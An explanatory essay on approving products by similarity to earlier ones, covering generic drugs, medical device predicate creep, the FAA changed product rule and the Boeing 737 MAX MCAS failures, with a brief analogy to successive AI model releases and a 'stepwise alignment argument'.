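# Approving new products by their similarity to earlier ones: aircraft, medical devices and AI models

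## What it means to approve a product by comparison with an earlier one

Comparison-based approval is a way of deciding whether a new product may go on sale by examining how it differs from one that a regulator has already accepted. The maker names the earlier product, shows that the new one is close enough to it, and supplies new evidence mainly on the differences. In the United States, generic drugs, changed versions of existing aircraft, and most of the medical devices that officials review before sale reach the market this way. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also allows a version of it.

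A regulator can approve a new product by examining it fully or by comparing it with one already accepted. A full examination requires evidence about the product itself, such as trials, stress tests and an analysis of the ways it could fail, while a comparison requires a description of both products and a rule for comparing them. Similarity is usually easier to show than safety, but it establishes safety only if the earlier product was safe and the new one shares whatever made it safe.

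The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that gap to decide part of *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), a lawsuit over a pacemaker. In 1982 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, let Medtronic sell a pacemaker lead because it was "substantially equivalent" to leads already on the market. A patient whose pacemaker failed sued over the design. Medtronic argued that the FDA's finding counted as a federal design requirement, which state law could not override. The Court disagreed. Quoting the lower court, it described the review as "focused on equivalence, not safety", and added that a device that matches a risky older one may be risky too. The FDA had also told Medtronic in writing that the finding was not official approval.

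### The four parts of a comparison

Approving a product by comparison with an earlier one requires a reference product, a test of similarity, a decision about which parts of the new product to re-examine, and a rule for what happens if the reference later proves unsafe. Generic drugs are a useful example because US rules specify all four.

The reference product is the earlier, approved product with which a new one is compared. The FDA's *Referencing Approved Drug Products in ANDA Submissions* (2020) explains that, for generics, the agency generally names only drugs that have themselves passed a full review for safety and effectiveness, so one generic does not normally serve as the reference for another. The original references for medical devices, by contrast, were whatever devices were already on sale in 1976, when Congress first gave the FDA control over new devices before they reached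 the market. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that nobody had ever systematically assessed those devices one by one, and therefore concluded that clearing a new device by comparison was not a finding that the device was safe or effective.

The test of similarity for a generic drug is fairly strict. The drug must have the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route into the body as its reference drug. It must also be bioequivalent, meaning that the ingredient reaches its site of action at about the same rate and to about the same extent. Much of this can be measured. The test for aircraft and medical devices depends more on judgement, because two machines can be similar in some respects and differ in others.

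The regulator still examines part of the product afresh. The maker of a generic drug must prove that it matches the original and meet the usual manufacturing standards, but does not have to run its own trials of safety and effectiveness. With aircraft, it is harder to decide what needs fresh proof. The preamble to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), a rule on the safety standards that a changed aircraft must meet, explains how this is usually decided. The maker is responsible for the whole altered aircraft, because a change in one place can affect parts that nobody touched, but it need not prove again anything for which the original proof still holds. Somebody has to judge which of the old proofs still hold, and if they wrongly accept one, nobody repeats the test that would have exposed the mistake.

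Last, the reference may fail after others have relied on it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension of approval of an abbreviated new drug application*, if the FDA determines that a maker withdrew a reference drug from sale for reasons of safety or effectiveness, it notifies the makers of the generics that depend on that drug, gives them 30 days to comment, and then suspends their approvals. A generic keeps its approval only if the agency finds that the reason for the withdrawal does not apply to it. Devices had no such mechanism when Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010), in *Left to Their Own Devices*, reviewed the system. The statute explicitly allowed the FDA to recall or suspend a device that had gone through full approval, but it had no matching provision for devices cleared by comparison.

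### Why regulators use it

A new design lacks the good evidence that years of service provide. A part that has flown for two decades has been through combinations of weather, wear and careless maintenance that no test programme would include. The FAA saw little sense in forcing changes on well-understood designs with an acceptable record just to satisfy a newer standard. It made exceptions where regulators wrote the new standard to correct a fault in that design, and where the service record has no bearing on the standard. The Institute of Medicine likewise allowed that long clinical use gives at least some confidence in old devices, even unassessed ones. But a record without failures is evidence only if people report failures, and the Institute found the data on harm after sale too thin to be a useful guide to safety.

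Comparison also takes far less time. FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review of a high-risk device and 20 hours on a comparison, according to figures from a 1987 congressional hearing that the U.S. Supreme Court cited. Hines and colleagues report that in fiscal year 2006 the average full review took 283 days from start to finish and the average comparison took 54.

The burden of review also affects safety, because a better product does no good while it waits for approval. Congress spared equivalent devices the full review partly so that improvements to existing ones could reach patients quickly. Similarly, when the FAA proposed to hold changed aircraft to more of the current standards, one commenter predicted that makers would stop changing existing designs, and so would make no safety improvements. The agency did not accept that its rule would discourage such improvements.

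The remaining reason is that new work can introduce new faults. The FAA argued that redoing areas that a change does not affect could be unreasonably costly and could make the aircraft less safe, through "unforeseen developmental problems". An old part with known weaknesses may be a safer choice than a new part with unknown ones, even when the new part meets a higher standard.

### Similarity does not carry over from link to link

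All of these reasons apply to a single comparison between a new product and a well-tried one. They weaken when each new product becomes the reference for the next, because A can be similar enough to B, and B to C, without A being similar enough to C. If B may be worse than A by at most *d*, and C worse than B by at most *d*, then C may be worse than A by at most 2*d*. After *n* comparisons the limit is *n* times *d*, which may be far more than anyone would have accepted at once.

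Hines and colleagues give a chain of three devices as an example of what critics call predicate creep. In 2008 the FDA cleared a test that compares gene activity in a tumour with that of 15 common tumour types, to help find where a cancer began. The test was cleared by comparison with a 2005 program that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders from blood samples, and that program by comparison with a 1995 kit that screens for illegal drugs. All three use software to match a sample against a database, and the later two were approved on the basis of this one shared feature. The kind of sample, the condition and the consequences of a wrong answer all changed along the chain. The FAA had noticed the same pattern in aircraft, where each new model may differ little from the one before while the latest differs substantially from the original.

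The acceptable number of links in a chain of comparisons depends on the test. *The transitivity of bioequivalence testing* (1996) examined this for drugs under the usual criterion, which requires the average amount of a drug that the body absorbs to be between 80% and 125% of the amount for the reference drug. If the true differences between formulations are small or nil, one can be fairly confident that a drug two or three links from the original still matches it, but not that a drug six links away does. The problem gets worse as the individual studies gain statistical power, probably because a small study passes only drugs whose results fall near the middle of the permitted range, while a large one can also pass a drug whose true value is close to the edge.

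### Ten steps, worked through

Suppose a product works 95% of the time, and the regulator counts a new version as no worse than its reference if its success rate is at most 2 percentage points lower. In drug trials, this allowance is called the non-inferiority margin. If the regulator always compares a version with the one just before it, and each version uses the whole allowance, the first successor works 93% of the time, the second 91%, and the *n*th (95 − 2*n*)%. After ten steps, the success rate is 75%. The failure rate has risen from 5% to 25%, even though every version passed its test and no maker cheated.

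If every version is instead compared with the original, the lowest rate that can pass is 93% (95 − 2), however many versions came before.

| Version | Lowest permitted success rate, compared with the last version | Lowest permitted success rate, compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 95% |
| 1st successor | 93% | 93% |
| 2nd successor | 91% | 93% |
| 5th successor | 85% | 93% |
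| 10th successor | 75% | 93% |

The 75% is what the rule permits, not what one should expect, because some versions will be better than their predecessors and gains can cancel losses. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of eleven drug trials to see how often real decline, or "bio-creep", occurs. Each chain began with a drug that beat a placebo. Ten new drugs were then tested one after another. Each had to show that it kept at least half of the current standard drug's effect, and it became the new standard only if its estimated effect was higher than the standard's. This rule is gentler than the one in the worked example. As long as each drug's true effect stayed the same from trial to trial, a drug with almost no benefit passed in at most 6% of the chains, and in none under many settings.

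The worst figure rose to about 16% when the share of patients who respond to this class of drugs shrank steadily over the chain. The source of the new drugs also mattered a good deal. In one version of this scenario, no chain let through a useless drug when the new drugs came from a pool of fixed average quality, but 23% did when the new drugs were on average slightly worse than the current standard. Products derived from their immediate predecessors look more like the second case. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also found that chains that went wrong tended to start with an overrated drug, so a flattering early result can lead to a bad approval many steps later.

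### Why not always compare with the first?

A fixed reference also has a drawback, which is that it doesn't protect improvements made after the original. If the third version in the example works 98% of the time, a fourth that works 93% of the time still passes against the original, though users lose 5 points. To pass against the third version, it would have to reach 96%. A regulator could require both comparisons, which would block both a slow decline over many versions and a sudden drop between two.

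Reference products can become outdated or unavailable. The FDA has conceded that older reference devices might not closely reflect the technology in new ones, and it has considered steering makers towards more modern references. For drugs, the FDA generally picks a single product for all makers of a given generic to use in human tests, for consistency, and the current *Orange Book Preface*, which introduces its list of approved drugs, keeps to that practice. But in 2013 the cancer drug Doxil was in such short supply that makers could not get any to test against, so the FDA had them test against a generic, Lipodox, instead. To limit the possible harm, the agency still requires makers to match the original's formulation and labelling as far as the law demands, and uses the substitute only for tests that need a physical product.

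A middle course is possible when a maker has to test against a recent product. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the allowed loss at least partly on the trials that first compared the reference drug with a placebo, and not just on its results in a later head-to-head trial. The comparison product can then change while the allowed loss stays tied to the original evidence.

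AI developers replace their models every few months. One could argue that the current model is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its developers intend, and that the next model differs from it only slightly, so the next model is aligned too. The same reasoning would then apply to each later model. We can call this the stepwise alignment argument.

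## The FAA changed product rule: which safety standards a changed aircraft must meet

The FAA must approve the design of a new airliner model before the model can enter service in the United States. To receive this approval, called a type certificate, the design must meet a list of airworthiness rules, each in the version in force on a particular date. This list is the design's certification basis. The FAA revises the rules as technology changes and faults come to light. If a manufacturer later alters an aircraft that was approved in 1990, the changed product rule determines whether the altered version must meet the 1990 rules or today's. The changed product rule consists of two sections of the Code of Federal Regulations, 14 CFR 21.19 and 21.101.

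A changed aircraft must meet safety standards in every part. Regulators compare it with the earlier aircraft to decide which edition of the standards applies to each part and which earlier proofs of compliance still count. By contrast, they approve a generic drug because it matches the reference drug.

### Old standards that lasted for decades

Until the early 1940s, an aircraft maker that wanted to fit a different engine had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the standards then current. This was a small burden because the standards hardly changed from year to year. Once they began to change quickly, the gap between old and new standards could be so wide that a maker might drop even a change that would have made the aircraft safer, as the FAA recounted when it proposed the rule in 1997. The FAA's predecessor therefore began to require a new certificate only when a change was extensive.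 For other changes, an amended type certificate, which approves a changed version of an existing design, was enough. Firms other than the original maker could use a supplemental type certificate instead.

A maker that amended its certificate could choose between the standards already in it and the current ones. The agency could require later standards if the old ones did not cover a novel feature, but it had no authority to do so just to make the aircraft safer.

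The meaning of "extensive" also shifted. In the early 1950s, someone converted a popular four-seat aircraft from one engine to two on an amended certificate. The conversion made the aircraft considerably more complex and changed how it handled, so the regulator began to require a new certificate for any change in the number of engines. It then granted many exemptions. In the 1980s, for example, it let three applicants convert three-engined Boeing 727s to two engines without a new certificate, on condition that every area the conversion affected met current standards. The FAA later built that condition into the changed product rule.

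By 1997 some aircraft designs had changed greatly through successive amendments to their certificates. The FAA described a jet airliner that had become about 40% longer and 92% heavier at take-off than the original, although no single change had been large enough to require a new certificate. A small twin-engine piston aircraft had gained turboprop engines, a longer and taller fuselage, different landing gear, a modified wing and 42% more take-off weight. Manufacturers were launching fewer completely new designs, partly because development had become expensive, and some airliners in production descended from models certified 25 years earlier. The FAA did not call these aircraft unsafe. It said that in practice they had features that addressed the intent of most current standards, although manufacturers did not have to demonstrate this.

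Makers of new designs also had a commercial complaint, because they had to meet standards that their competitors' updated older models could avoid. One commenter told the FAA that it had no business manipulating competition. In the final rule of June 2000, the FAA replied that the concern about competition had helped prompt the change but that safety justified it. The agency wanted an aircraft that had become essentially new through a series of changes to be about as safe as a comparable new one. It could not quantify the costs or benefits, because that would have required forecasting every future change to every model.

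The 2000 rule, which became mandatory for airliners in December 2001, requires the maker to start with the standards in force on the day it applies for approval and to justify using any earlier ones. Under the old system, the maker started with its old standards, and the FAA had to show why later ones should apply. A less strict version of the rule covers the smallest aircraft.

### Does the aircraft need a new type certificate?

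The procedure covers only major changes. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Minor changes go through a simpler process.

A major change is substantial if the FAA finds that the new design, power, thrust or weight differs so much from the original that the aircraft needs "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". The maker must then apply for a new type certificate, and the entire aircraft must meet today's standards. In 1997, the FAA gave examples of changes that would typically be substantial, including moving the wing from the top of the fuselage to the bottom and moving the engines from the tail to the wings. Under the agency's current guidance, a change is substantial when most of the existing evidence no longer applies to the new aircraft.

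FAA staff work from Order 8110.48A, an internal instruction on how to establish the certification basis of a changed product. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026), the order aims to apply the latest requirements "to the greatest extent practicable". In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), an industry committee that the FAA set up to review the rule reported that thin guidance had led to inconsistent decisions, and that people had sometimes failed to consider whether a new certificate was needed. The committee also found that makers who rearrange an aircraft's main layout typically treat the result as a new product and apply for a new certificate without doing the analysis. The test may therefore have forced few makers to change their plans.

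### Is the change significant?

If the aircraft can keep its old certificate, the next question is whether the change is significant. The eCFR's current *Changes to Type Certificates* makes a change automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. For example, replacing a metal wing with a composite one alters the principles of construction, and adding a pressurised cabin to an unpressurised aircraft invalidates the assumptions. In 1997 the FAA gave a new cargo door as an example of a significant change and a small increase in weight as an example of a non-significant one.

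If the FAA finds the change not significant, the maker may use older standards, but not ones older than those already in the certificate. If the FAA finds it significant, the change and the areas it affects must meet today's standards, apart from the exceptions described below. The "assumptions" category is the loosest, and the industry committee later noted a perception that officials used it as a "wild card" to classify changes as significant.

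When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it must consider the change together with all previous relevant changes to the design and all related revisions of the standards since, so several modest changes can add up to a significant one. In 2000, the agency settled that a maker counts earlier changes from the latest certification basis, not the original one.

The United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority had objected to the draft on nearly this point. It wanted accumulated change to be judged against the original design standard, and complained that one of the exceptions considered only the effect of a single change. The dispute was over whether to compare a changed aircraft with its predecessor or with the original. The FAA's choice of the predecessor is easier to defend for aircraft than for a product whose quality merely drifts, because a significant change brings part of the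 aircraft up to newer standards and the next comparison starts from that improved part, although parts that no change has touched do not improve in this way.

### Which parts have to meet today's standards?

After a significant change, the maker has to work out which areas the change affects. These include more than the parts it replaces. A heavier engine, for instance, alters the loads on the wing and the way the aircraft flies. The rule then allows older standards in three situations:

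- **The change does not affect the area.** Here the FAA's preference for well-tried parts over new ones prevails.
- **The newer standard would not contribute materially to safety.** The maker can point to other features that compensate, or to a relevant service record that shows a similar level of safety.
- **Compliance would be impractical.** In the 1997 proposal, this meant that the cost would be out of proportion to the gain in safety. The cost could include redesigning neighbouring parts to make room for the new one.

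Even then, some newer standards apply. The FAA can make a standard retroactive, and it can impose special conditions on a novel feature that no existing standard covers. An application also expires after five years for an airliner and three for most other products. If the work takes longer, the maker has to accept a later application date and meet the standards in effect on that date.

The British regulator also objected to the exception for unaffected areas. It saw no reason to let a product use outdated standards indefinitely just because it was changed rather than new, and it wanted a point beyond which even unaffected areas had to meet newer standards. The FAA adopted the exception without such a limit.

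In December 2012 the FAA changed the wording of the rule. The 2000 text required applicants to show that "the changed product" complied, while the amended text requires this for "the change and areas affected by the change". Since unaffected areas already had an exception, the edit mostly brought the wording into line with the rule's effect. On a plain reading, though, it also changed what happens when someone overlooks an affected part. Previously the whole aircraft had to be considered unless someone made a case for leaving a part out, whereas now a part is considered only if someone notices that the change affects it.

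### An invented cargo aircraft

Suppose a maker has built a 150-seat jet since 1990 and lengthened its fuselage in 2005. The FAA judged that change significant, so the fuselage met the 2005 standards while the wings, engines and flight controls stayed under the 1990 standards. In 2026 the maker applies to sell a cargo version with a large door near the front, a stronger floor and no seats. The engines, wings and maximum take-off weight stay the same.

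The cargo version probably doesn't need a new certificate, because most of the evidence about the wings, the engines and the main systems still holds. But the change is significant, because it includes a cargo door and the aircraft now carries freight instead of passengers, which alters its general configuration. The 2026 standards therefore apply to the change and everything it affects.

That clearly includes the door, the frame around the opening, the floor and the smoke detectors on the main deck. It is less clear whether it includes handling, because freight can sit where passengers did not and shift the centre of gravity. The maker promises to load the aircraft within the existing limits, and the FAA accepts the old flight tests as still valid, so nobody repeats them.

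Two hydraulic lines run close together under the new floor. Suppose a standard adopted in 2015 requires more distance between such lines, so that one burst cannot cut both. Moving them would require redesigning the whole underfloor area, which would cost $60 million for the planned fleet. The maker estimates that the move would prevent 0.01 accidents over the fleet's life. At $300 million per accident, the benefit is $3 million, a twentieth of the cost. The FAA grants an exception because compliance would be impractical, on condition that the maker puts a shield between the lines.

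| Part of the cargo version | Does the change affect it? | Standards it must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Door, surrounding frame and floor | Yes | 2026 |
| Smoke detectors on the main deck | Yes | 2026 |
| Hydraulic lines under the floor | Yes, with an exception | 2005, plus the shield |
| Rest of the fuselage | No | 2005 |
| Wings, engines and flight controls | No | 1990 |

The new aircraft therefore meets standards from three different years. Most of the old standards are reasonably well justified, since the parts have flown for decades. The exception for the hydraulic lines is less so, because it depends on the maker's own estimate of how likely a very rare event is. If that estimate is too low by a factor of twenty, the benefit equals the cost.

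### Why old designs may be the best evidence available

John Downer, who studies how experts assess dangerous technologies, makes what may be the strongest argument for this approach. His book *Rational Accidents* (2024) argues that nobody can establish the extreme reliability of modern airliners by testing them, and that experts instead infer it from the long service of earlier aircraft with closely similar designs.

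Regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a test runs for *T* hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. Showing a rate below one in a billion would therefore take three billion hours of testing without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need more than 3,400 years to fly that long.

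Laboratory tests and calculations do not remove the difficulty. An engineer can estimate that two systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, will rarely fail together, but the estimate holds only if they fail independently. A shared wire or a mechanic's mistake could disable both. To trust the estimate to one part in a billion, the engineer would have to be almost certain of having thought of every such link, and no test can provide that certainty. Links that nobody thought of can show up once the aircraft is in service. Manufacturers then correct them and carry the corrections into the next model.

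If this is right, an aircraft that keeps most of an earlier design may have better evidence of safety than a completely new one that meets every current standard, because standards cover only the hazards their drafters knew about.

The argument from past flights works only if designs change slowly, because those flights are evidence about a new aircraft only to the extent that it resembles the old one. A redesigned part has no service record, and an old part may behave differently when the parts around it change. Changing many things at once therefore quickly makes the earlier record less relevant, even if each change is small.

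It also needs a great many flights. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year adds 15 million hours annually, so it would take 200 years to reach three billion. Even a very successful model cannot fly enough hours to demonstrate its reliability to this standard. The evidence has to be pooled from several generations of aircraft, which makes their similarity more important. A commenter on the FAA's 1997 proposal worried that an older model, which may not have flown enough to meet a rare hazard, could "bask in the glow" of a newer version that had guarded against it. The FAA answered in the final rule that only the record of the version in question would count, which prevents this borrowing but does not solve the shortage of hours.

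The third requirement is honest investigation of accidents. A crash improves later designs only if investigators find the real cause and makers act on it. If a maker can blame a design fault on the crew, the fault stays in the design and the safety record looks better than it should. The Boeing 737 family had been in service for half a century when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, so a long lineage is not enough by itself.

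### The attempt at reform since 2020

Those crashes led Congress to pass the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 117 covers the certification of changed products. The FAA worked on the issue with regulators from other countries in the International Authorities Working Group (IAWG), and the group's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) proposed changes to both the rule and its guidance. In April 2024 the FAA set up the industry committee to work out the details, and the committee delivered 14 recommendations that December. By then the rule had been in force for about 25 years. The FAA then asked for more, including definitions of 14 key terms, among them "affected area" and "impractical".

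The committee's main proposal in 2024 was a clearer test for when a changed aircraft needs a new certificate. For airliners, it would require one when at least three of these five conditions hold:

- The main layout or overall construction changes, for example from an all-metal to an all-composite airframe.
- A major dimension changes by more than a set amount, such as 40% for fuselage length or 30% for wing area.
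- Changes to critical systems add up to an extensive effect on the aircraft's architecture or on how the crew interacts with it.
- The engines use a different principle of propulsion.
- Thrust or maximum take-off weight changes by more than 45%.

Even the jet that the FAA used as an example in 1997 could have kept its old certificate under this test, unless something else had changed. Its 92% gain in weight easily meets the last condition, and its 40% gain in length is right at the threshold for another, so on those figures it meets two conditions at most.

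The committee rejected a limit based on weight or thrust alone. Such a limit would be simple and predictable, but it would be a poor measure of how much of the old evidence no longer applied. The committee cited a Cessna business jet whose weight or thrust had grown by up to 87% without requiring a nearly complete new investigation. This example is weaker support than it seems, because it relies on past decisions being correct, and concern about their quality was one reason for the review.

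The regulators and the committee disagreed most clearly about what a changed aircraft should be compared with. The IAWG wanted to measure change from a "reference type design", a version of the aircraft that met the standards of a single date throughout, with no exceptions. The committee was generally against using a separate reference, and feared that a ban on exceptions would discourage makers from updating their aircraft. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), the committee had moved towards a compromise in which a certificate could have several reference designs, but each would have to comply as a whole with the standards of one date. A maker could then move the reference forward only by bringing the entire aircraft up to a newer standard. This would guard against gradual drift, because unchanged parts could not remain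 at an older standard each time the reference moved.

The committee also recommends, however, that later revisions of a standard no longer count when judging whether a change is significant, so that the decision depends only on the change in the aircraft. The FAA had counted these revisions because, as it said in 2000, they could be a sign that the old assumptions no longer held. Excluding them would make decisions more consistent, but it would also remove one of the ways in which decades of new safety knowledge can bring an old design under newer standards.

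The addendum defines affected areas more broadly, to include handling, pilot workload and human factors as well as physical parts. Makers would have to repeat the search for affected areas as the design develops. The addendum also notes that new software can change what an aircraft does without any physical change. Yet its proposed examples for helicopters list flight-deck software updates as not significant, because they generally introduce no new aircraft-level hazards. The example excludes updates that affect how the crew interacts with the helicopter.

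Finding the affected areas also depends on good records of the old design. In its 2024 ballot, the aircraft maker Textron Aviation asked what would happen if the system safety assessments the method relies on did not exist, since most products had no proper ones until 2012 or later. It may therefore be harder to show which areas a change does not affect on older aircraft.

Nobody on the committee formally dissented. In 2024, 12 of the 25 voting members agreed with the report as written, 11 agreed with comments and two did not submit a ballot. In 2026, 16 of 23 agreed as written, six agreed with comments or exceptions and one did not submit a ballot. The votes are weak evidence that the proposals go far enough, because the voters represented manufacturers, suppliers and trade associations, while the regulators attended as observers. Some members still raised objections in their 2024 comments.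 Textron wrote that last-minute revisions had left members too little time for a full review, and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association did not want the new thresholds applied to small aircraft already in service.

The committee's recommendations are not binding, and the FAA would have to put changes to the rule through formal rulemaking. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, but the text in force on 17 August 2026 contained none of the proposed changes. The eCFR dates the latest amendment of section 21.101 to February 2024, before the committee existed. Section 344, a legal provision cited in a document published by the EPA (2024), requires a final rule within three years. Until the FAA issues one, manufacturers can still keep the unaffected parts of an old design under old standards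 indefinitely.

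## The Boeing 737 MAX and its MCAS software

The Boeing 737 has kept its original type certificate longer than any other jet airliner still in production. The FAA approved the first version in December 1967 and has approved every later model, including the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, by amending that certificate. By 10 March 2019, two MAX 8s had crashed, killing 346 people. In each crash, a single faulty sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

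### Fifty years of amendments

The 737 has had four generations: the originals of the late 1960s, the Classic from 1984, the Next Generation from 1997 and the MAX. Each new generation brought different engines, more range and better fuel economy. Such a long series is not unusual. After the crashes, the US Transportation Secretary appointed five aviation safety experts to the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) pointed out that the certificate of the Airbus A320 family had 43 amendments, compared with 13 for the 737.

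How much the 737 MAX differs from earlier 737s depends on which model it is compared with. By Boeing's published dimensions, the MAX 8 is about 38% longer than the 737-100 of 1967 and can weigh about 65% more at take-off. But Boeing and the FAA compared it with the 737-800 of 1998, which is almost the same length and can weigh only about 4% less at take-off. Boeing listed 12 significant changes from that model, including heavier engines, a stronger wing and new wingtips. MCAS came under the eleventh item, "system revisions". The FAA concluded that the changes were not extensive enough to require a new certificate.

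The FAA later asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how it had approved the MAX's flight controls. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a changed 737, and that they and Boeing had followed the rules for deciding this. But the team thought the guidance behind those rules was inadequate. The guidance dealt with large structural changes and did not treat new software, or a new role for the pilots, as a reason to require a new certificate.

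The MAX therefore met a mixture of standards. New and affected parts generally had to meet the standards in force when Boeing applied in 2012, but the certificate listed exceptions for about 40 regulations. Some of the design still relied on the 1967 approval. The basic layout of the electronics, for example, had hardly changed. Each flight-control function had its own computer system, only loosely connected to the others.

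### The exception for crew alerting

The 737 MAX kept some older parts of the 737's design, including the system that warns pilots of faults. Boeing's newer airliners list faults in order of urgency on a central screen, but on the 737 a master light comes on and the pilots look for separate lights that identify the problem, much as they did in the 1960s.

The current standard, 14 CFR 25.1322, dates from 2010. It divides alerts into warnings, cautions and advisories. Warnings need an immediate response, cautions need one soon, and advisories are less urgent. Warnings and cautions must get the pilots' attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The system must keep false alerts to a minimum, and pilots must be able to silence a false alert that interferes with flying the aircraft.

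The certificate's data sheet did not make clear which paragraphs of this standard the MAX met, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review needed considerable background knowledge to work it out. The aircraft met the general requirements and those on warnings and colours. A separate condition covered cautions. The paragraphs on advisories, the use of two senses and false alerts were not on the list.

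The gap also weakened a newer rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, which requires a manufacturer to show that ordinary trained pilots can safely use the cockpit equipment, both item by item and in combination. According to the data sheet, this rule covered the whole aircraft, but Boeing applied it only in part. Boeing could hardly have applied it fully, because the alerting system did not fully meet the current standard. Boeing did not identify MCAS as something that had to comply, and nobody selected it for closer study of how pilots would work with it, so no human-factors tests examined whether its design was adequate.

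On both accident flights, a single faulty sensor made the captain's control column shake, as if the aircraft were about to stall, and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The paragraph on false alerts addresses almost exactly this situation. We can't know whether either crew would have survived with a modern alerting system, but they would probably have had less to sort out.

### Why the MAX needed MCAS

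The 737 sits low to the ground. This was convenient in the 1960s, when many airports had little equipment for loading bags, but it limits the room under the wings for modern engines, which save fuel partly by having wider fans. To fit them, Boeing lengthened the nose landing gear and mounted the MAX's engines further forward and higher than those of the 737-800.

The engines' new position changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. At high angles of attack, the MAX's large engine casings produced lift of their own. Because they sat ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, this lift tended to raise the nose further. The pilot would feel the control column become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, but airworthiness rules require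 that the pilot has to pull harder and harder to get closer to one.

MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column heavier. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and it gave no signal to the crew. Pilots and autopilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, which means balancing it so that nobody has to keep pulling or pushing the column. Using it to change the feel of the column was new on the 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that the FAA would probably have demanded a separate analysis if its technical staff had fully understood this.

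The software took the angle of attack from a small vane on the side of the nose. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight and did not compare it with the other. If that vane stuck or gave a false reading, MCAS would respond as though the aircraft were about to stall.

The changed product rule covered changes and the areas they affected. It did not cover the vanes, because Boeing had not altered them and MCAS did not affect how they worked. But MCAS made a vane failure much more serious, since a bad vane that produced only false warnings on the 737-800 could also move the tail on the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators also examine the areas that affect a change. Its members wanted makers to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until they show otherwise.

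### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. That version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and it extended MCAS to cover that. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the force on a tail surface varies with the square of the airspeed, so at half the speed the stabiliser has to move about four times as far to have the same effect.

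The low-speed version of MCAS also lacked a safeguard that the original had. The original activated only if the aircraft was at a high angle of attack and a second instrument showed that it was pulling hard through a turn. Boeing removed the second condition because an aircraft can stall at low speed without pulling hard. As a result, a false reading from one angle-of-attack vane was enough to activate the software.

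MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it took about two seconds to reach the old limit of 0.6 degrees and more than nine to reach the new limit of 2.5 degrees. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser could have moved 1.1 degrees. The old limit would have stopped the movement at 0.6 degrees even if the pilots did nothing, but under the new one, a pilot who took ten seconds to react would face more than twice the movement that Boeing had considered manageable.

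A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control column. But MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches if the vane still showed a high angle. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reversed only 1.5, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees out of position after three rounds.

Boeing's hazard assessment did not keep up with changes to MCAS. Regulators usually allow a "catastrophic" failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "major" one once in 100,000. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major in ordinary flight and hazardous in more extreme flight. For the hazardous case, it assumed that the aircraft would be flying in those extreme conditions only one-thousandth of the time. This allowed the system itself to fail about once in 10,000 hours, because 1/1,000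 × 1/10,000 is one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. Both accidents happened in ordinary flight, for which Boeing had rated the failure as only major.

The team also found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some of the safety documents it gave the FAA, to describe the low-speed version. Boeing had reused parts of the 737-800's safety analysis without checking closely enough that they still applied. Many of the MAX's documents were revisions of those for the older aircraft, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several documents, each covering part of an existing system. Comparison-based approval is especially prone to this fault, because a maker that describes a product by its differences may never write down how a new function works from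 beginning to end.

### The four-second pilot

The assumption about pilots was older than the MAX. Under FAA guidance, test pilots simulating certain failures had to wait three seconds after noticing the problem before acting, and manufacturers usually allowed one second for noticing it. Boeing used the total of four seconds as an estimate of how quickly airline pilots would respond correctly.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no study supporting these times. The three-second figure went back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much slower responses, even to events the pilots expected. Private pilots in several FAA studies took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on an ordinary flight does not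 know what is about to fail or what to do about it.

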